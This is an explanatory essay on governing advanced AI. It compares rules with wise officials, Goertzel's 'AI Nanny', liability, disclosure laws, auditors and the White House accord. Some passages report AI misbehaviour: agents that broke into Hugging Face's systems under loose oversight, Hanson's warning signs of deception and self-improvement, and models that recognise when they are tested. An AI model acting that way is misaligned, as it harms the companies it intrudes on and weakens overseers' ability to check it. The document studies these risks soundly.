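More than five years passed between the first proposal and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. If the computing power used to train leading models grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it rose about 5,000-fold in that time. But the postponements did not affect the main duties for the most advanced models. The Commission wanted more time for the other rules because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. This kind of delay matters to job applicants rejected by faulty software, but it has little to do with superintelligence.

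Even a detailed law leaves a lot to judgement. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the scope of this duty depends on the uncertain definition of "serious incident". The Act defines the term by results, such as a death or serious damage to property. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers and did no lasting damage, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. LawAI would prefer officials to interpret the definition according to its purpose, which means trusting them to understand that purpose.

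*Radical Optionality* would give officials even more room for judgement. It recommends building strong regulators with flexible powers and good information before anyone knows exactly which rules they will need. These regulators could respond to a new danger faster than the EU did, but companies would find them harder to predict.

### What dull rules do well

A company planning a $1 billion training run can read a rule beforehand to learn what it must do. If an official misapplies the rule, the company can ask a court to check the decision against the text. The rule also keeps working when a mediocre official replaces a brilliant one. The German sociologist Max Weber considered this impersonality a strength of bureaucracy, but he also feared it would trap people.

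Sandberg argued in the debate of January 2026 that dull documents can also influence whole countries. International rules against money laundering are an example. The Financial Action Task Force writes standards, sends experts to review how countries apply them and publicly lists the countries that fall short. A former official who helped to design those standards argues in Fortune (2026) that they changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for a treaty, because both governments and banks had duties and evasion was costly. The official is hardly a neutral judge of the system, and criminals still launder a lot of money. But the system shows that competing countries can follow detailed common rules.

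Bureaucracies also have established ways to choose who is in charge. ControlAI proposes an American AI regulator with several commissioners serving staggered terms. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The NRC has a similar structure, which was meant to protect it from political pressure.

That protection proved weaker than it looked. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes how the White House placed the NRC under the supervision of its budget office in 2025 and ordered the commission to license reactors faster. The White House also told the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want more electricity for AI. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. An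 agency whose rules can make it less dependent on the character of its staff still depends on the character of the politicians above it.

### Who counts as wise?

Anyone who prefers wisdom to rules has to explain who picks the wise, who can remove them and what happens if they make a mistake. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, set standards for governing superintelligence but left most of these questions unanswered. They define wisdom as the ability to reliably "get the most important things at least approximately right". A wise decision-maker knows the limits of their own knowledge and can give up even a fundamental belief rather than continue with a disastrous plan.

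Those who favour wise judgement think superintelligence would require unusual wisdom because it would upset assumptions built into human institutions and raise unsettled philosophical and religious questions. They also want decision-makers to understand the technology themselves, because a leader who cannot follow a technical argument has to choose between experts who disagree without being able to assess their reasoning.

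Choosing those experts is difficult for the same reason. Rubin points out in *Beneficial Precaution* that outsiders can no longer understand most technical research, and asks what policymakers should do when some specialists predict a catastrophe and others dismiss the idea. With superintelligence, a government's choice of experts nearly determines its policy, since Yudkowsky would ban it and More would rely on courts and insurers.

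Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to act quickly, unless they can slow AI down enough for ordinary politics to keep up. This would include changing constitutions quickly and imposing worldwide arrangements much faster than countries usually agree on treaties. Such speed could prevent a catastrophe if the leaders were wise. But leaders who can quickly change a constitution can also cancel an election, so unwise leaders would become harder to remove. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that superintelligence could undermine accountability and consent, but they leave the design of institutions to later research.

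### A nanny for 200 years

Goertzel made a more definite proposal, which was to put a machine in charge. His "AI Nanny" would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, control a huge number of robots and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Meanwhile, humanity would learn how to create a superintelligence safely. Goertzel thought that enforcing Kurzweil's narrow bans would require something like this, because small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he presented the Nanny as one plausible reason why superintelligence might not arrive for centuries.

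Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be a wise ruler, but most of its safeguards are rules, something like a constitution. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to help abolish disease and scarcity, listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

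Goertzel saw two ways to install the Nanny. One powerful group could do so without asking anyone, or the strongest governments could cooperate more closely than they do now. The builders might secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel answered that they would have a good reason not to, because people who suspected this might capture and torture them to get the password. He also thought an open, international and democratic project would make such a trick less likely. This second answer is much better, but governments that could cooperate that well might also be able to agree on a halt, which would not require giving a machine control of the world.

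Nobody could remove the Nanny early. If researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thought people could put up with this because they would be living well in the meantime. He replied only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

Goertzel called the idea odious, but he said the same about government and asked for a realistic alternative that was less odious. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, would presumably reject the idea. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* quotes his view that hoping for an enlightened absolute power to look after humanity has turned out badly in the past. He wants every person to be able to direct a superintelligence, though Meta has spent tens of millions of dollars opposing candidates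 who favour AI regulation.

*Nanny AI* also reports a technical objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the Singularity Institute. They suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI first. Goertzel thought the Nanny would be much easier because it would not have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. But he was expecting an AI whose designers had written its goals down explicitly, and he conceded that the job might be harder with a system they understood only weakly. Designers understand today's models only weakly, so the objection is stronger now than when he answered it.

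### Spreading control

Goertzel's more recent proposals would put nobody in charge. He and Pitt had already looked for an alternative to both holding AI back and plunging ahead recklessly in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Salmon reports in *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (2026) that by January 2026 Goertzel was arguing that developers should build compassion into advanced AI and release it on a decentralised, participatory basis. In a foreword that Wood quotes in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), Goertzel also argues that people from many communities should help to govern AI because their different views would improve everyone's understanding of it.

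A decentralised network does not need anyone to pick a wise ruler. Users can abandon a bad system, and programmers can copy its code and correct the copy. But they cannot make other people stop using the faulty version, so these remedies work much better for mistakes that harm the system's users than for mistakes that harm strangers. Control may also be less equal than the word "decentralised" suggests. Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET, belongs to an alliance whose members share a digital currency, and if they voted in proportion to their holdings, the largest holders would decide.

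The technologist Jaron Lanier, who debated Goertzel, objected that "some human has to be responsible" for what an AI does, however autonomous it is. If a criminal gang attacked the hospital with a model that thousands of volunteers had built, the hospital might find nobody worth suing. Goertzel replied that people can choose to recognise an AI as an autonomous agent, and that the old rules will not work for ever. Such recognition might help the hospital one day if the AI had money of its own, but it does not help now.

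### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to avoid having to pick who is wise. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred has to consider what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky suggested that the first superintelligence should do this for all of humanity and act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be and had matured together for longer.

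The AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop and look for where those wishes agreed. It would trust a prediction less if the result was uncertain, if the person's wishes contradicted one another or if the person today would find the result hard to understand. As Yudkowsky first described it, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would need much more agreement to do something than to prevent something, and if the predictions were too chaotic, it would shut down safely instead of guessing.

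When asked whether a rare group of wiser people might have better goals than everyone else, Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving such people extra weight. If programmers decided who counted as wise, he wrote, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He tested his own choices by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted advice on how not to ruin the future. He would not want them to use their own standards to decide who was wise, so he did not think he should either.

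The programmers would still choose the method of prediction, and Yudkowsky admitted that their choice might greatly affect the future. They could also refuse to launch the AI. They could appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a refusal the programmers could try another method, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts in total. Choosing freely among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits. After the final launch they would have no special power, and only humanity's predicted wishes could replace the system.

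Those wishes might be bad. Yudkowsky thought it possible that only 20% of people would turn out to be kind even after this improvement, and that the other 80% would vote to exclude them. He refused to prevent this by writing in a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The main remaining protection is the Last Judge, whom the programmers would have to pick, so the scheme still needs at least one wise person.

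Nobody has worked out how to build such a system, and Yudkowsky no longer trusts anyone to try. According to Stellar Moments, he now has some hope of making people more intelligent instead, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed that way. For example, engineers might copy the minds of a hundred extremely cautious people into computers, though someone would first have to choose those people. The hundred could then alter one member of the group and watch what happened before going further.

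### The scientists at Asilomar

Biologists in the 1970s did restrain themselves for a while. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous ones would have to wait. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites this moratorium as an example of one that ended quickly.

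In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines, and researchers who ignored them could lose their grants. The research later proved safer than people had feared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines. Berg and his fellow organisers had chosen the participants, mostly from their own field, and had kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. The public could not remove the organisers, but NIH could correct their mistakes because their judgement had become written rules that officials could change.

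AI developers would find this hard to copy. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, and few had anything to sell. In January 2017 AI researchers and others also met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. No public funder could enforce these principles on privately funded companies, which have raced one another since. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would like us to have the collective wisdom to keep postponing human-level machines until they are safe, but he thinks history gives us little reason to count on it.

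### Contempt for ordinary people

In 2003, Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of contempt for democracy, which he thought came from contempt for the general public. It reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He found it ironic that people who claimed to serve humanity despised ordinary humans, and warned that such movements always cause misery when they get power. Others have since also called for public control. In Fortune (2026), a writer who helped build a social media company argues that AI will serve the public interest only if the public is in charge of it.

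Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, published a year after Hibbard's attack, answers part of it. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their deeper wishes. Hibbard was not satisfied and wrote a separate critique of the new theory. He wanted to give power to people as they are, rather than to a prediction of what they might become, as Yudkowsky proposed.

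The difference would matter a great deal to anyone who disagreed with the AI. Yudkowsky thought the AI might reasonably stay completely silent, because arguing with people could stop them from working out their own philosophy. He also required members of the SL4 list to donate to the Singularity Institute before arguing about what the AI would decide, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a permanent pass. He was trying to stop them from wasting time, and anyone could point out a problem for free. But Hibbard's complaint would be entirely fair if a government charged citizens for discussing its plans.

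Bostrom and colleagues write that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she share the benefits. They are less certain that she should have a say. They raise the possibility, without recommending it, that a superintelligence might understand people's preferences so well that their votes would only make the results worse, and that taking part in politics might come to seem quaint. They also worry that an AI could be so persuasive that people would agree to almost anything, and suggest that consent might then count only if the person had their own AI adviser.

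Hibbard's charge fits Yudkowsky less well today, since he has written a popular book to persuade the public and wants governments to act. He still has good reason to doubt that most voters understand AI, but ordinary people can learn a lot about a technical question if they have enough time. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, although NIH had just issued its guidelines. It then appointed a panel of residents from outside the field, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. The panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. This was close to what the experts at Asilomar had decided, and the council agreed to it in February 1977.

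A national panel on AI would have a harder job, because the experts disagree much more and the companies have far more money at stake. The government would also have to decide who sat on the panel. It could choose the members by lot, as courts choose jurors, to avoid having to judge who is wise.

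## How can responsibility be divided between governments and developers?

Nobody has identified a person or institution wise enough to be put in charge of AI alone, so most practical proposals divide the responsibility. The five main arrangements, some already in force, all let developers decide whether to build a system, at least for now. They differ in who checks the system and who pays for any harm it causes.

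| Arrangement | Who decides on building and release | Who checks safety | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | The developer | Insurers beforehand, courts afterwards | The developer and its insurer |
| Disclosure laws | The developer | The developer, while officials and the public read what it reports | The developer, which also risks fines for failing to report |
| Outside auditors | The developer | Auditors the developer hires | The developer |
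| State capacity now, rules later | The developer, until the government steps in | Government testers and independent evaluators | The developer |
| Open global investment | The developer, within government rules | The government and the company's board | The developer, and so its shareholders around the world |

### Making developers pay

Instead of an AI agency, More would rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. In a comment under Wood's essay, he listed ordinary lawsuits, product recalls, property and contract law, and insurance. A company that expects to pay for its accidents will spend on precautions as long as each dollar prevents more than a dollar of damage. The company chooses the precautions, so no official has to understand the model. This answers both Yudkowsky's old complaint about ignorant regulators and More's fear of a captured agency.

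Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage greater than its worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $100 billion. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it has, and its shareholders aren't liable for the rest, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would save society 20 times its cost, but the company would be $4 billion better off without it.

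A company worth $3 trillion would take the precaution, since its own expected loss would be $30 billion. Liability therefore gives the richest developers the strongest incentive to be careful, unless they can put their riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. If a legislature required the smaller company to carry $1 trillion of cover before it started training, an insurer would charge at least 1% of that, or $10 billion. The insurer would charge far less if the company took the $5 billion precaution, so the company would take it.

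The insurer would have to be able to pay, though. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies against very large losses, had well under $1 trillion of capital in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers also have no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate a price. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they don't want to cover a risk they can't price.

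American nuclear power companies partly avoid this problem by sharing the cost of accidents. The owner of each site buys about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give every developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But a pool of that size would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

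The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could "go FOOM", suggested another fix in June 2023. Under his "foom liability", developers would pay extra for small accidents that resemble the early stages of a catastrophe. The damages would be (M + H) × Fᴺ, where H is the harm done, M is a fixed amount that makes even a nearly harmless accident expensive, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the accident. The signs include self-improvement, deception, careless monitoring by the owner and stealing other people's property.

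The breach of Hugging Face arguably showed four of the signs. The agents acted independently, they could do a wide range of tasks, they broke into another company's systems to take something, and OpenAI was not watching them closely. If the harm was $10 million, M was also $10 million and F was 3, OpenAI would owe $20 million × 3⁴, or $1.62 billion. An equally harmful accident with all eight signs would cost the developer $131 billion, enough to bankrupt the company in the earlier example.

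*Foom Liability* (2023), a blog post about the idea, records its writer's first reaction that it amounted to a near-total ban on human-level AI. Whether it does depends on the multiplier, F. With F at 1.5, OpenAI would owe only about $100 million for the same breach. Developers would therefore lobby hard over the multiplier, which would again create a risk of capture. Hanson's rule also depends on small accidents happening first. If an AI behaved well until nobody could stop it, its developer would owe nothing in the meantime.

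Existing law leaves it unclear what developers are responsible for. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a class action that a campaign group and a law firm have brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. They argue that OpenAI violated a California computer fraud law, and that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is uncertain which laws apply.

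EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product, so that people injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The patients in the imaginary hospital attack might be able to use this rule, but they would still have to persuade a court that the model was defective and that the defect, as well as the gang's crime, caused their injuries. The hospital could not use it, because the directive compensates only individuals.

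*Radical Optionality* supports liability but doubts that current law gives companies enough reason for care, and asks legislatures to reform it soon.

### Making developers report

Laws in California, New York and the EU leave decisions to developers but require them to reveal how they manage catastrophic risks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU AI Act and its code of practice |
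|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Main documents | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | A published safety framework | A detailed framework and a report on each model, partly for officials only |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
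| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

*Radical Optionality* distinguishes between publishing information and reporting it to an office. Academics, journalists and rival companies can study a published document, but it cannot safely contain trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model. An office can receive these details if it can keep them secret. The American states rely mainly on publication and the EU mainly on reporting, but the two methods would work better together.

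The state laws mostly require documents that the leading companies were already producing voluntarily, but California's law also requires the companies it covers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can weaken its framework later, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, a company could still drop a promise to halt training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it could not legally do so in secret.

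For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while the Californian fine of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could treat the Californian fine as a small expense. It might worry more about a lawsuit, since the hospital's lawyers could use a missing or false report as evidence.

Disclosure also helps governments track work that is hidden inside a company. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found from using their own models. But *Radical Optionality* argues that state governments generally cannot keep detailed technical secrets secure or make good use of them, and that a federal office should do that job instead. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would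 each have sent the government one email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

An employee may be the only person who can tell the government that a report is misleading. California's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team has ordinary protection for reporting illegal conduct, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. A bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who told a federal agency about a substantial and specific danger. In the EU, protection for people who report violations of the AI Act began in August 2026, although most of the leading developers' staff work in the United States.

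These laws answer some of the objections to licensing. They cost little, and their thresholds exempt small developers. They also let outsiders judge a company's claims for themselves, which makes it harder for a single agency captured by industry to hide a problem. But the developer still does most of the testing, and the laws give officials in California and New York no power to stop a model, even after reading an alarming report about it.

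Federal law could also cancel the state rules, as Anthropic's draft bill would in part. *Radical Optionality* advises Congress to replace state rules only after deciding what the federal rules should be. Congress enacted just 27 laws in 2023, so if it cancelled state laws first, it might leave nothing in their place for years.

### Letting outsiders check

Developers would be less able to hide bad results if somebody else did the testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of control. On 3 December, the companies agreed dates for each layer.

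| What the Accord asks for | What the companies promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards will be |
| An internal team that checks the controls | A team by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| An external auditor or evaluator | An auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who may do the job, and when the audit must end |
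| An independent committee of the board | To aim for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The companies may hire their auditors a month before they agree on the standards those auditors will apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no date for finishing an audit. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it.

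An internal team helps only if managers listen to it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives pressed for faster testing. An outside auditor is harder to overrule, and an independent committee that received the auditor's report could not easily claim that it didn't know about the findings.

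But the companies choose and pay their auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor". In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm complains that the Accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could approve controls it had helped to design, or agree to examine so little that a good result meant almost nothing. Desai's complaint is correct, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and she would gain from the strict qualifications she recommends.

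An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Their results, published in 2013, show that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

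The six companies could do the same by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Repeating the tests would be harder than repeating a smoke measurement, because evaluators disagree about how to test a model and few people have the skills to do it. The auditors would also need the right to publish unwelcome findings, a right that Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to limit in their agreements with outside evaluators.

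*Radical Optionality* proposes that auditors check both whether a company follows its safety policy and whether the policy is good enough. The first check is much easier. In the imaginary case of the model that gives better advice about viruses, the company's policy allowed the release, so an auditor might confirm that the company had followed it exactly. Only someone with the authority to reject the policy could have prevented the release.

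Using auditors therefore answers the objection that officials know too little and weakens the objection that developers judge themselves, but it does not change who makes the decision. The Accord also does not bind developers that have not signed it, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese company. It raises the possibility of making its terms law later, and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start.

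### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* recommends that governments use the time before such a law to become competent. They would avoid strict rules for now but spend almost unlimited money on expert staff, testing, secure information sharing and emergency planning. For example, the United States could keep a reserve of private experts for officials to call in at short notice. Its existing testing centre would get a firm legal basis and a larger budget. Britain was giving its own institute roughly ten times as much money as the American centre received, and *Radical Optionality* considers even that far too little.

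Officials could also prepare conditional rules. For example, a rule might require a developer to add specified safeguards before releasing a model, but only if tests showed that the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Companies whose models could not do this would pay only for the test, and they would know in advance what they would have to do if a later model could.

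The same approach applies to definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. The legislature would have needed to pass a new law to lower the limit, whereas an agency with power over the definition could have changed it much faster. Small companies had reason to want the fixed limit, though, because it meant officials could not extend the rules to them later.

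The plan is cheap for developers but could be expensive for taxpayers. *Radical Optionality* argues that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of some good effect would justify the cost many times over. But that depends on how large the effect is. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of reducing the risk of a $10 trillion loss. To break even, it must reduce that risk by two percentage points when it works, because 5% of 2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A programme that could prevent human extinction would break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. A government with an unlimited budget would also have little reason to notice which programmes were failing.

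*Radical Optionality* warned about unprepared governments in April 2026, and events since then support that warning. A testing office with experienced staff might have settled the case of Anthropic's two suspended models within days, and the company might have understood the reasons for the decision.

However, the American government saw the summer's breaches and still chose a voluntary agreement. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that changes in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a congressional task force's earlier report. Preparing an agency does not ensure that politicians will use it. They would have to recognise the danger at a time when the companies had the most money to lose and were lobbying hardest.

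This arrangement addresses the objection that governments write bad rules because they act before they understand the technology. It does not resolve Yudkowsky's objection that governments may not get a clear warning. If an AI began to improve itself rapidly, officials might have the right staff and legal powers but too little time to use them.

### Selling shares to the world

Most of these plans assume that a company's owners will want it to behave responsibly if the law gives them the right incentives. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considers who those owners should be. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, under rules set by a government, and that people all over the world be able to buy their shares. The companies would have stronger internal governance and better protection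 against a state taking their property. International agreements could add safeguards.

Bostrom describes the present situation as an imperfect version of this plan. He does not claim to be highly convinced by it, but he wanted people to be able to compare it with a state project or a new international organisation. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the idea, he considers it robust because it relies on property rights, which have been tested for much longer than any new scheme for governing AI. Both individuals and foreign governments could invest.

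Shared ownership might make a race less dangerous. In the race model that Bostrom built with Armstrong and Shulman, teams give up fewer precautions when they mind a rival's success less. A country whose citizens own part of a foreign developer would benefit from its success. But a share of the profits would do little to reassure a government that feared another country's military superintelligence.

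Wide ownership could also partly fix the weakness in liability. Imagine a pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company in the world, including the $100 billion developer that runs a 1% risk of a $10 trillion loss. If a quarter of that loss fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose $25 billion on their shares and another $1 billion on the developer's. At a 1% risk, its expected loss is $260 million. Its share of the cost of the $5 billion precaution would be only $50 million, so it should vote for the precaution, while a founder whose fortune is entirely in the developer's shares would vote against it.

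Founders often win shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Large funds also tend to support the managers of the companies they invest in. The stronger corporate governance Bostrom proposes would have to change this before wide ownership made much difference to safety.

Open investment would not share the benefits equally either. If AI made a company a hundred times more valuable, $1,000 of its shares would become worth $100,000, but someone with no savings would have no shares to gain from. The girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues wrote about would benefit only if her family or government had bought shares, or if some other rule gave her part of the gains.

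The plan avoids giving one government full control of advanced AI, and it offers foreigners more than a national project would. It relies mostly on the host government's rules for safety, so every objection about capture and ignorance still applies. Bostrom also assumes that somebody will build human-level AI, which makes the plan useless to anyone who wants a halt.

### When the government is a customer

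A government that sets safety rules may also want AI for its own purposes. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two sides later failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to be able to use them for all lawful purposes.

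In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. The label allows the Defense Department to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The courts disagreed about the government's behaviour. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani,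 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Four days after the ruling, its chief executive signed the Accord at the White House.

The department had a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. An army cannot depend on a system whose maker might disable it during an operation, and many people would object to a company's directors overruling an elected government on which lawful military operations to carry out. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually just stop buying. *Radical Optionality*, written before either ruling, argued that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a negotiation.

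It also recognised that a government might need such powers in a real emergency. If a developer had a dangerous model and refused to secure it, officials might have to remove it from important systems immediately. A law that prevented this would protect honest developers from a vindictive president, but it would also stop a responsible president from acting against reckless developers. This is why *Radical Optionality* does not recommend a large expansion of emergency powers.

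The dispute makes Hibbard's position harder to defend. He expected voters to make the government control dangerous developers, but here the developer wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government resisted them. Under a licensing system, officials who were angry about a military contract might have been able to delay the company's next model. With a state project, the government would not have needed an outside supplier's cooperation, so it would not have faced the limits the supplier wanted.

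Keeping the buyer and the regulator apart would reduce this danger, much as Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The White House has done the reverse with the Accord. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force dealing with the companies. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who took part in the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Both men know a lot about foreign threats, but their agencies want to use the technology.

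*Radical Optionality* suggests another safeguard, a law allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such a law might prevent a president from using AI to break the law on a scale that would once have needed thousands of willing people. Engineers would need a reliable way to test whether a system refuses illegal orders, which would be difficult with models that can recognise when they are being tested. The law would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the department was asking only for lawful uses. For it to settle a dispute like that, Congress would first have to decide whether fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance should be lawful, instead of leaving that to be settled by contract.
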